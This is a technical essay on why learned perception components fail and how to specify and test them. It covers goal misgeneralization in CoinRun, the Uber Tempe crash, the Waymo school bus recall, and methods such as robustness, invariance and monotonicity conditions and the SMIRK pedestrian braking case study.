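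The collection contained no pictures of healthy adults, which would have distinguished a classifier that detects illness from one that detects age. Pictures held back from the same collection for testing would have the same pattern of age and illness, so a classifier that relied entirely on age could still get a high test score.

The highlighted shoulders suggest that the network used age, but they don't show how much. It may also have used real signs of disease in the lungs. Testing it on adults without Covid-19 would give a clearer answer. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), a review of Covid-19 imaging studies, recommends matching the ages of the groups and testing on data from elsewhere. It also suggests testing on X-rays from before the pandemic, which need no new labels because any report of Covid-19 in them must be wrong.

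Removing the children would not have been enough to fix the collections. They mostly combine X-rays from older sources with Covid-19 X-rays from newer ones, as Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues point out in *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* (2021). A network could learn to recognise the source instead of the disease, so the researchers warn that published results may be too optimistic.

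### The coin at the right-hand end

In the X-ray project, doctors found the unwanted rule because they happened to look at the highlighted pictures. Researchers can study the same effect more directly in a video game, where they control every example and can move one object at a time.

In CoinRun, a figure starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained programs to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and the training algorithm makes rewarded actions more likely. The programs earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. This reward matched the researchers' goal exactly, but in every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

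When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the trained players mostly ran past it to the right-hand end, still avoiding enemies competently. The training levels were consistent with "go to the coin", "go to the right" and "go to the tall wall", but further experiments suggested that the players had learned "go to the right". Players trained with several different random seeds behaved the same way, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed the problem.

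*CoinRun* (2023) reports a repetition with 100,000 training levels, in which the trained player got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. A crude program that only switched at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent, because a player that keeps moving right often hits the coin by accident. The 3.63-point difference may come from the trained player's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained player kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

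Langosco and colleagues also trained a player to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red line, and the player headed for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Neither the training examples nor the reward can settle whether this was a mistake, because the target in training was always both yellow and a line. Someone would have to decide whether the colour or the shape mattered.

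### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, was driving itself at about 45 mph on a lit road at night. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The sequence below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

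| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to her | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
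| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected her early enough, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when it predicted where she would go next, so it could no longer tell that she was steadily crossing the road. It expected a newly classified bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along the lane, as most cyclists do, but she was walking her bicycle across it.

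Because the system predicted her path wrongly, it recognised the danger too late for the car to stop. Its software limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let deceleration increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop, so it must start braking about 2.1 seconds before it would reach the obstacle. At 2.5 seconds before impact, a prediction based on her actual movement would still have left just enough time, but the system recognised the danger only at 1.2 seconds. It then delayed braking for another second, because Uber's engineers had worried about violent reactions to false alarms and expected the person in the driver's seat to take over.

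The decisions to discard earlier positions and to delay braking were part of the written design. NTSB also found that this design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. Engineers could have found these faults by reading the design, and after the crash Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. The changing classes may have arisen because the detector met a case that its examples had left open, but a log of classes isn't enough to determine why the classifier assigned them or which training pictures would have changed its output.

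Better classification was also only one of several ways to prevent the death. The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. The car's original Volvo emergency brake was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and found that the brake would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

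### Waymo and the stopped school bus

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its stop signals are on. Anyone who sees a car drive past the flashing lights can therefore tell that it is wrong without labelled examples. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly broke this rule in Austin, and others did the same in Atlanta. They often slowed or stopped, then drove on while the signals were still on.

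Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long been designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on to clear the path. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

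The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo installed new software in all of them between 5 and 17 November. The new version no longer gave clearing the way for other vehicles priority over remaining stopped for a bus with active signals. Waymo also mentioned other improvements around school buses, but its recall report does not mention added training data. The law had already decided which aim should come first when both applied. More recordings of buses could not have established that by themselves, though they might have made the predictions more accurate.

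Waymo did collect data separately. In a statement in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company said it had worked with the school district to record light patterns under various conditions and was reviewing the results. Reviewing recordings doesn't necessarily involve training on them, so the statement doesn't establish what the data changed in the cars.

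Waymo said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district had doubts. A letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* lists 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district. Those five are weak evidence against the update, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. Later incidents are harder to dismiss, and the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

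One of these, on 12 January, had a different cause from the one in the recall. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, as did five other vehicles. The rule about school buses was clear and the car asked the right question, but the person supplied a wrong label.

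Later in 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator as writing that most of the incidents had occurred after the date of the remedy. NHTSA wants to identify their causes, and NTSB has its own investigation. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools close for part of that period, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it. Testing the claim that the cars do better than people would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met and what share of human drivers pass a stopped bus.

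These incidents show that an update to one part of a system can make the whole car break a rule it had been following. A brake supplier who changes a disc can recalculate the stopping distance, whereas Waymo discovered the effect of its new prediction method by monitoring cars that were already carrying passengers. The incidents don't show that a component had learned one of two rules that both fit its examples, since Waymo attributes the original fault to the way its software weighed two aims.

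### More varied data and larger models

Many developers would reply that the data in these experiments were too uniform and the networks too small. Results from the game CoinRun support this objection. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the players became much better at seeking it out. A player that always runs to the right misses some of those coins and loses the reward, so training discourages that habit.

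The variation in training doesn't even have to match what the player will meet later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes players that trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level and then handled coins placed anywhere in the level.

The same remedy worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained players to find a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner, and then enlarged the area in which it could lie. The players did better, but they kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large. The two games, though simple, needed different amounts of variation, and the researchers learned how much was enough by testing with the coin or the cheese in new places. They could do this because they already suspected that position was the problem. In the X-ray project, nobody thought of varying age until the doctors asked about the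 shoulders.

Very large collections may contain useful variation that nobody planned. D'Amour and colleagues tested this with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network trained first on a much bigger collection of pictures and then on ImageNet. The figures in brackets are standard deviations in percentage points.

| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
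| Correct on pixelated photographs | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Correct on photographs with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Correct on ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Pairs of copies that disagree on an ObjectNet picture | 50.9% | 25.3% |

BiT, the larger network, is more accurate on every test, and its copies disagree half as often on ObjectNet. Their accuracies are also closer together on pixelated photographs. But when the contrast changes, their accuracies are further apart than those of the smaller network's copies, and about twenty times further apart than on ordinary photographs. The comparison may make BiT look more consistent than it is, because all its copies started from the same pre-trained network and the seed affected only the final stage of training. Both models date from 2020, so the percentages can't be applied to the much larger networks that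 developers train now.

The copies also make some of the same mistakes on ObjectNet. Two copies of ResNet-50 agree on 49.1 per cent of the pictures, but each is right about only 25.9 per cent, so they must give the same wrong answer for at least 23.2 per cent. Two copies of BiT, the larger network, agree on 74.7 per cent and are each right about 52.0 per cent, so they must give the same wrong answer for at least 22.7 per cent. BiT's copies disagree about half as often as ResNet-50's, but the minimum share of common mistakes is almost the same. A developer who compares copies to find doubtful cases would miss these mistakes because the copies agree on them.

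## Writing down the part of the requirement that can be written

The makers of the stove alarm have no rule for burning sugar under a glass lid, but they can write down some of what they want. For example, they can require the alarm to respond the same way when someone dims the kitchen lamp. This is a partial specification, a written condition that correct behaviour must meet but that does not settle every case. It doesn't determine whether a pan is dangerous, but if the alarm sounds for the pan in bright light and not in dim light, one of the two responses must be wrong.

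In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues sort the conditions that researchers have written for neural networks into eleven overlapping categories. They think it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a network that imitates human perception, although engineers can often write one for the whole system that contains it. Even so, the categories of robustness, invariance, monotonicity, and pre- and postconditions can each supply part of a specification for a heat or collision detector.

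### Robustness to small changes

A component is robust at a picture x if small changes to x don't alter its answer. Write f(x) for the answer, δ for a change to the pixel values and μ(δ) for the size of that change. For a component that answers yes or no, the condition is

if μ(δ) < β, then f(x + δ) = f(x)

Engineers choose the limit β and how to measure the size of a change. For example, they can measure it by the pixel that changes most, on a scale from 0 to 255. They could take a recording of smoking oil that sets off the alarm and require the alarm to keep reacting as long as no pixel changes by more than 2. People can hardly see such changes, but researchers have often found ones that switch a network's answer.

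Seshia and colleagues also define global robustness, which extends the condition to every possible picture, but this is too strict for a yes-or-no component. Changes of at most 2 can turn any picture into any other in 128 steps, so if the answer had to stay the same at every step, the alarm would have to give the same answer for a cold stove and a kitchen fire. Engineers can therefore require robustness only around pictures they choose, leaving out borderline ones, where a tiny change may rightly alter the answer.

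Requiring robustness around labelled pictures specifies the answer for only a tiny fraction of possible pictures. Suppose a camera has 400 black-or-white pixels, and switching any one pixel of a labelled picture must not change the answer. Each label then determines the answer for 401 pictures, the labelled one and its 400 variants, so 10,000 labels cover at most about four million of the roughly 10¹²⁰ possible pictures.

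### Invariance

Some large changes should make no difference either. To express this, engineers group the possible inputs into classes and require that

f(x₁) = f(x₂) whenever x₁ and x₂ are in the same class

For the stove alarm, one class might contain pictures of the same smoking pan on the left ring and on the right ring, and darker versions of both. The engineers can test this condition without knowing the correct answer for any of the pictures.

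The people writing the specification need to know what the component is for. Seshia and colleagues describe a network that reports whether a picture contains a car. Moving or enlarging the car should not change that network's answer. For an emergency brake, however, enlarging the car can matter, because a car looks larger when it is closer.

Many functions can remain possible even after an invariance rules out most of them. Suppose the sixteen-pixel camera's pixels form a square, and every picture must get the same answer as its mirror image. Of the 65,536 pictures, 256 are their own mirror images and the rest form pairs, which gives 32,896 classes. The number of possible functions falls from 2^65,536 to 2^32,896, but the answer for any class without a labelled picture can still be yes or no.

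Many changes that people consider irrelevant, such as swapping a steel pan for a blue one, are hard to describe in pixels. Seshia and colleagues therefore propose comparing scenes instead of pictures. A scene s is a description in meaningful terms, such as the pan's position and colour. A process R, which they call rendering, turns this description into a picture R(s). The component must then give similar outputs for the pictures of any two similar scenes. To use this condition, engineers have to decide which scenes count as similar, and they need a way to produce the pictures, such as a simulator or an image generator.

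### Monotonicity

Where inputs have a natural order, engineers can require the output to follow it:

if x₁ ≤ x₂, then f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂)

For an emergency brake, "react" counts as higher than "don't react". If the brake reacts to an obstacle 20 metres ahead, it must also react to the same obstacle at 15 metres when nothing else has changed.

For an alarm that reads a thermometer in whole degrees from 0 to 300, this condition leaves only 302 of the 2³⁰¹ possible functions. Of these, 300 have a threshold from 1 to 300 degrees, one always triggers the alarm, and one never does. But the condition would be wrong if the alarm should also react to the very low readings of a broken sensor.

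Pictures have no such order, since a brighter picture doesn't mean a hotter pan. The makers could instead film an empty pan as it heats up, keeping everything else the same, and require that once the alarm starts, it doesn't stop. They wouldn't have to decide when the pan became dangerous.

Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, tested whether medical predictions met a monotonicity condition. They used data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to train models that predict a person's risk of developing diabetes within periods of one to ten years. Anyone who develops diabetes within three years has also developed it within five, so the predicted risk should never fall as the period gets longer. The neural networks' predictions fell at least once for over 99 per cent of patients, as did those of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision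 trees. For two other methods, the figure was about 20 per cent.

The researchers trained a separate model for each period, so the ten predictions could contradict each other. They could count the contradictions without knowing who later became ill. The method with the fewest contradictions was the least accurate at predicting five-year risk, so the count measured something different from accuracy.

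### Preconditions and postconditions

The most general of these conditions has the form

if P(x), then Q(x, f(x))

The precondition P selects some of the inputs, and the postcondition Q limits the output for those inputs. The ACAS Xu rule about distant, slow aircraft had this form. Software could search all the encounters the rule covered because each consisted of only five numbers.

In *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, Wei, Jia and colleagues trained networks to meet such conditions without exception. One of their networks predicts where a database stores the entry for a given key, such as a customer number. The database keeps its entries in order, so even a key that isn't in it has a correct place between two neighbours. The prediction must never be off by more than a set number of places. After each round of training, a verification program searches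 for keys that break this condition. The researchers' system adds these keys to the training data with correct labels, and training starts again. For a database of 145,000 keys, the whole process took four hours.

A network can break a rule that holds for all its training data, so the extra rounds are necessary. They are practical because these networks usually have fewer than a dozen inputs and the database supplies the correct answer for every key. The makers of the stove alarm have neither advantage. They can write "if oil is burning, the alarm shall react", but they have no formula that identifies all the pictures of burning oil.

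### Listing what counts as a pedestrian

Engineers who write conditions from memory may forget the same cases that are missing from their data. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi, Guo and colleagues, 2019) proposes extracting a universally accepted benchmark for a concept that is hard to specify, such as "pedestrian". Developers can then compare their data set and trained model with the benchmark to find gaps.

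Such a benchmark might list people on foot, on scooters and in wheelchairs. If no training picture shows a wheelchair, the developers know to collect some that do. They can also set a separate recognition rate for wheelchair users. The makers of the stove alarm might start from fire brigades' records of how kitchen fires began.

A list of varieties is easier to write than a definition, and other people can check it for omissions. But someone still has to decide which pictures belong under each entry, and the list needs an entry for cases like the woman in Arizona, who was walking beside a bicycle.

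### Measuring how much distortion people tolerate

Robustness conditions need a limit, which engineers often choose arbitrarily. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, derive the limit from people's performance. They argue that if a change to a picture doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the component's either.

They needed a measure of distortion that matches what people see. For example, brightening a dark picture may help people recognise a car, while brightening a bright one by the same amount may hide the car. So they used a published score of image quality and defined the visual change as 1 minus that score. This value is 0 if people can't see the alteration or if it improves the picture, and it approaches 1 as the picture becomes unrecognisable.

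About 2,000 people then looked at pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers had distorted some of the pictures in one of eight ways, including blur, noise and artificial frost. They sorted the pictures by visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. For frost, accuracy dropped at a visual change of 0.84. People's answers stopped matching their answers for the original pictures at 0.91. This gave two requirements for frost:

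- Accuracy: with a visual change of up to 0.84, the component must be at least as accurate as on the original pictures.
- Agreement: with a visual change of up to 0.91, the component must keep its original answer at least as often as it does when the distortion is minimal.

Developers can check agreement without any labels, because they only compare the component's answers with one another.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image networks, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. A network passes only if there is strong evidence that it meets the requirement, so a failure does not prove that it falls short. With added noise, for instance, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points, so the drop could be due to chance. Other failures were clear, such as when one network's accuracy fell from 99.5 to 94.1 per cent on small,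 low-resolution pictures with frost. Hu and colleagues were not surprised, since nobody had trained the networks on the full range of distortions that people tolerate.

The limits apply only to similar pictures and the same task. For the low-resolution pictures, the frost limit for accuracy was 0.61 instead of 0.84. So the makers of the stove alarm would have to repeat the experiment with kitchen scenes and ask people about danger instead of cars. Meeting the requirements also doesn't by itself make a component useful. An alarm that never goes off satisfies the agreement requirement, since distortion never changes its answer.

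### Rules about the output alone

Some answers are wrong whatever the picture shows. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe a collection of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long, in which a network has to label every road user and traffic light. There are 41 possible labels and 243 logical rules about which combinations a network may give. One rule forbids a traffic light from being red and green at once:

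not (red and green)

Researchers trained six state-of-the-art networks on these videos. Each network scores every label and assigns those that score above a chosen threshold. Whatever the threshold, at least 89 per cent of predictions broke at least one rule. One network correctly labelled a traffic light as red, then labelled the same light as both red and green in the next frame.

Some labels in the training data also broke the rules, such as by marking a vehicle as both approaching and moving away. Developers can therefore use the rules to correct their examples as well as their networks. They can also design a network so that its output always obeys the rules. Such a network cannot label a light as both red and green, but it can still choose the wrong colour.

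Because these rules don't refer to the picture, a network that labels every red light as green could satisfy all of them. The rules also need several outputs that can contradict one another. An end-to-end brake has only one output, "brake" or "don't brake", so such a rule has nothing to compare.

### From a sentence to a thousand test pictures

Rules about the road scene itself have to connect the picture with the output. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) presents a five-step method for testing such rules without translating them into pixels. The method uses an image generator, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions.

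1. Engineers write a rule in the form "if [precondition], then the component shall [postcondition]", using terms from a fixed glossary. One example forbids the component to accelerate when another vehicle is no more than 10 metres ahead in its lane.
2. A program labels the training pictures with the glossary terms that apply to them. For driving scenes, it works from a graph that records the position of each vehicle and lane. For photographs of faces and animals, the researchers used a model that answers questions about pictures, such as whether an animal has feathers.
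3. The researchers select the pictures that match the precondition and use them to adjust the image generator. Without this adjustment, the generated pictures differed from the training pictures. For example, they showed cars driving in the opposite direction, and the camera's vertical perspective shifted.
4. The adjusted generator produces 1,000 new pictures from the text of the precondition.
5. The component under test processes each picture, and a program checks its output against the postcondition. In this example, the requested acceleration must not be above zero.

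The example comes from a Virginia law against following another vehicle too closely. The researchers made the rule weaker than the law so that a component that breaks the rule also breaks the law. They chose 10 metres because they considered it shorter than the usual recommended gap of at least two seconds. However, a car at 18 km/h covers 10 metres in two seconds. Below that speed the recommended gap is shorter than 10 metres, so the rule would forbid a car from pulling away normally in a queue. Anyone who reads the rule can find this fault and correct it, for example by adding a minimum speed.

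Mozumder and colleagues tested 19 rules on networks for handwritten digits, faces and simulated driving. On average, 91.9 per cent of the generated pictures matched their rule's precondition, and the networks failed tests for 17 of the 19 rules. They then tested three animal classifiers on four more rules, such as one requiring an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs to be labelled as some kind of bird. The classifiers passed between 93.7 and 99.5 per cent of these tests.

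A failed test can mean that the requirement is too broad rather than that the component is faulty. One driving rule required the car to slow down if a red or yellow light controlled its lane, and the driving network often broke it. When the researchers looked at the pictures, they found that the lights were red but a long way down the road. They suggested that a developer might limit the rule to lights within 25 metres.

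Another rule required the car to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. The researchers inspected 30 of the failures and found a vehicle within 10 metres in every picture, so the network had been right not to accelerate. The generator had learned the distance badly. After the researchers removed pictures with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead from the generator's training data, only one of 1,000 tests failed, and that picture didn't match the precondition either.

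Mozumder and colleagues report false alarms as a share of all tests, not of failures, and that share stayed below 11.5 per cent. For the green-light rule it was 11.3 per cent, even though every failure they inspected was a false alarm. So for at least one of the 17 rules with failures, the tests had probably found nothing wrong with the network.

### Changing what the rule doesn't mention

A year later, some of the same researchers combined such rules with invariance in *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026). They start with pictures for which a network already obeys a rule. An image editor then changes something that the rule doesn't mention, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead, and the network should still obey the rule. A second model compares the pictures before and after the change and describes what the failures have in common. They use this description to choose the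 next changes.

They tested the rule against accelerating towards a vehicle within 10 metres. The table gives the share of edited pictures for which the network broke the rule.

| Change to the vehicle ahead | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Green | 39.7% |
| Green truck | 25.5% |
| Blue | 11.3% |
| Truck | 10.5% |

The tests found failures with green vehicles, although nobody had written a rule about green. The engineers had only listed colour as something that shouldn't matter. The researchers also found failures when vehicles were teal, a colour missing from their original list. Averaged over all the networks and rules, 16.3 per cent of tests failed, and 93.4 per cent of the edited pictures still met the precondition.

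One of the rules required a small NASA rover to label a pedestrian in its path as a pedestrian. The method relies on experts to decide which features are irrelevant to each rule. The type of vehicle, for instance, doesn't matter for the rule about keeping a distance, but it does for a rule about stopped school buses, which would no longer apply if the editor turned the bus into an ordinary car.

### Who decides that a pedestrian is present

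All rules of this kind face the objection that they use the concept nobody has defined. The precondition of "If a pedestrian is in the path, brake" describes the street, but the component receives only pixels, so someone has to decide which pictures show a pedestrian. If developers had a program that decided this reliably, they could install it in the car instead of the component being tested.

The objection is right that the rule doesn't replace people's judgement. In *RBT4DNN*, people or learned models labelled the training pictures, a learned model drew the test pictures, and other learned models checked whether the test pictures matched the precondition. Any of these people or models can be wrong. The checking model for wavy hair was right only 70.8 per cent of the time. The researchers also looked at ten pictures that people had labelled as showing someone with glasses and wavy hair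 but that the checking models had rejected. In five, the labels were wrong.

Such mistakes in the tests matter more as the component improves. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test pictures for the braking rule contain no pedestrian, and that the component correctly doesn't brake for any of them. If it also fails to brake for 2 per cent of the other 950, there will be 69 failed tests, of which 19 are the component's mistakes. If it fails to brake for only 0.2 per cent, there will be about 52 failed tests, of which only two are the component's mistakes.

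The rule can expose errors even if nobody can apply it perfectly. A person has to look at only 69 pictures instead of 1,000, and can take a minute over each, while the car has a fraction of a second. That is usually enough to tell whether the error is in the component, the test picture or the rule. The tests of the red-light and green-light rules each led to a correction, though not to the driving network.

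Developers can also avoid some of the recognition work by using a simulator, where they place the pedestrians themselves, but they still have to decide whom to include. If neither the glossary nor the generator's training pictures include wheelchair users, the tests probably won't either, and a vehicle whose component passes every pedestrian test could still hit someone in a wheelchair. Comparing the component's output with the judgments of people or other models won't reveal the error if they all miss the same thing.

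Even rules that people can apply easily leave most cases undecided. An alarm that reacts to everything satisfies every rule of the form "if this is happening, the alarm shall react", just as it fits every positive example. The makers therefore also need rules that require silence, such as "if all the rings are off and nothing is smoking, the alarm shall stay silent". None of these rules covers most ordinary cooking, which falls between burning oil and a cold stove.

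An invariance could settle the case of burning sugar under a glass lid. If the makers declare lids irrelevant, the component must give the covered pan the same answer as an uncovered one, which they may already have labeled. But a lid can matter, because covering a burning pan is a standard way to put out the fire. The makers have to decide when a lid makes a pan safe before they write this condition.

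## Deriving measurable requirements from the surrounding system

Developers of a danger detector may be unable to define which pictures show danger, but they can often state what must not happen. A car must not hit a pedestrian, and a pan of oil must not catch fire before someone has had time to reach the stove. People can check these requirements by measuring distance and time. Engineers can therefore specify the whole system first and then work out how good the learned component has to be, much as brake engineers calculate the torque needed for a given stopping distance.

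### A minimum distance at all times

Seshia and colleagues write the requirement for a car with an automatic emergency brake as a formula:

G [car moving ⇒ dist(car, object) > Δ]

In the formula, G means "at all times" and ⇒ means "implies", so whenever the car is moving, its distance to any surrounding object must exceed a set minimum Δ. The formula contains no terms for pixels or pedestrians. It is written in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time, so a program can check a simulated drive against it.

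Engineers can work back from the formula to a requirement for the detector. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, can slow at 6.43 m/s² and must stay at least 2 metres from a stationary obstacle. It needs 31.1 metres to stop, so the detector must report the obstacle by the time it is 33.1 metres away. Missing the obstacle at 60 metres does no harm if the detector still reports it in time. If a person steps out 20 metres ahead, even a perfect detector can't keep the car 2 metres away.

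The detector's output therefore decides the outcome only in some scenes. Engineers can find these scenes by simulating each one twice, once with a detector that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. If the car gets too close only when the detector is always wrong, they look for pictures of that scene that the real detector gets wrong. Seshia and colleagues point out that such constraints guide the search for counterexamples but don't specify the network. In the example, the constraints establish that the detector must report an obstacle by 33.1 metres, but not whether a picture taken at that distance shows an obstacle or a shadow.

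A car that brakes for every shadow until it stands still never violates the formula, so engineers must separately limit needless braking.

### From "if and only if" to percentages

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, worked through a complete case and published the documents. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a documented argument that a learned component is safe. The method's six stages cover the scope of the argument and the component's requirements, data, training, testing and integration into the system.

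In SMIRK, a radar tracks objects ahead, and a program calculates how soon the car would reach each one if neither changed speed or direction. If that time is less than four seconds, a neural network searches the camera picture for pedestrians and draws a box around any it finds. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects pictures that differ too much from the training data. A few written rules reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If a detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full force.

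SMIRK's main requirement is to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers turned this into measurable requirements in several steps:

1. They defined "imminent" as less than four seconds from collision. They took this figure from an earlier system and checked it against braking distances.
2. They identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for nothing. A driver can often make up for a missed pedestrian by braking, but has almost no chance of counteracting needless braking.
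3. From the "if" they derived a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports less than four seconds. From the "only if" they derived a requirement to reject false detections that don't resemble the training data.
4. They limited the operating conditions to a rural road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.
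5. They set numerical limits for the component's errors, such as missing at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres.

Some of these numbers follow from others. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in most of the limits. The error rates have a weaker basis. The developers took the required 93 per cent accuracy from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and checked in their simulator that it was adequate. They didn't calculate it from an acceptable number of injuries.

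The third step also changes the meaning of the requirement. Neither a traffic cone nor someone in a wheelchair resembles the pedestrians in the training data, so a component that correctly rejects unfamiliar input could prevent the car from braking for a person.

Deriving an error rate from an acceptable number of collisions would require figures about roads and drivers. Suppose a car gets into an emergency with a pedestrian once every 100,000 km, and its driver fails to brake in one emergency out of ten. Then 100 million km of driving would include 1,000 emergencies, and in 100 of them only the automatic brake could prevent a collision. If people accept one collision over that distance, the brake may fail in 1 per cent of emergencies. The emergency rate and the driver's failure rate are domain assumptions, and if either is actually ten times higher, the expected number of collisions is too.

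The acceptable rate of false detections also depends on the rest of the system. SMIRK allows one false detection in every 1,000 pictures. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour. If the network examined all of them, the limit would permit 36 false detections an hour. But the network examines pictures only when the radar reports an approaching object, which excludes most of them. If the radar reported one for only ten seconds in every hour, the same limit would permit one false detection in ten hours.

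### What SMIRK achieved

An independent team tested the networks on 208,884 simulated pictures that the developers had not used in training. The table compares the results with the written requirements.

| Requirement | Pedestrian detector alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% accuracy within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
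| At most 0.1 false detections per 100 pictures within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| At most 1% of five-picture sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The system met the other two requirements. Its largest error in locating a pedestrian was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm, and it processed more than the required ten images per second.

The written requirement allows only 1 per cent of five-picture sequences to contain two or more misses, but Borg and colleagues allowed 3 per cent in their test. Using the looser limit, they conclude that the version with the anomaly detector meets every requirement. By the written requirements, that version fails too many sequences, and the version without the anomaly detector makes too many false detections, so neither meets them all. Writing the numbers down lets anyone with both documents find this discrepancy.

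The anomaly detector reduced the number of false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it also rejected 2,762 pictures in which the first network had found a pedestrian. All of these pedestrians were within 50 metres. The verification pictures showed only three people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The worker accounted for 2,546 of the additional misses. The training pictures showed adults in casual and business clothes, so the detector may have treated his work clothes as anomalous. The percentages could understate the consequences, because once SMIRK has rejected an object, it ignores that object regardless of what later pictures contain.

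A detection counts as false if the network's box and the true box overlap on less than half of the area they cover together. The anomaly detector rejected every cube and pyramid in the pictures, so the 23 remaining false detections were boxes that fitted a pedestrian badly. Braking for one of these detections would still have been right if the pedestrian had been on a collision course.

The developers then ran the complete system in 25 simulated scenarios. The scenarios vary in six properties, such as the pedestrian's speed and starting point. These can combine in 2,430 ways, and the 25 scenarios together include every pair of values. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. It often stopped far from the pedestrian, in one case 36 metres away, so four seconds is a long threshold for an "imminent" collision.

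In one of the two collisions, a person 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and hit them at 15.99 m/s. A car that decelerated at 6.43 m/s² from the start would have slowed to about 7 m/s by then. The detector had reacted at once, so something else in the car or the simulation must explain the result. The test still counted as a pass, because the requirement was to start braking.

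SMIRK never braked for a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid in the 13 scenarios that contained one. These results don't show how it would react to letterboxes or drifting plastic bags. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their negative examples had little variety, since nothing appears in a simulator unless someone puts it there. They consider how to specify negative examples for simulated data an open question.

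### How many trials an error rate needs

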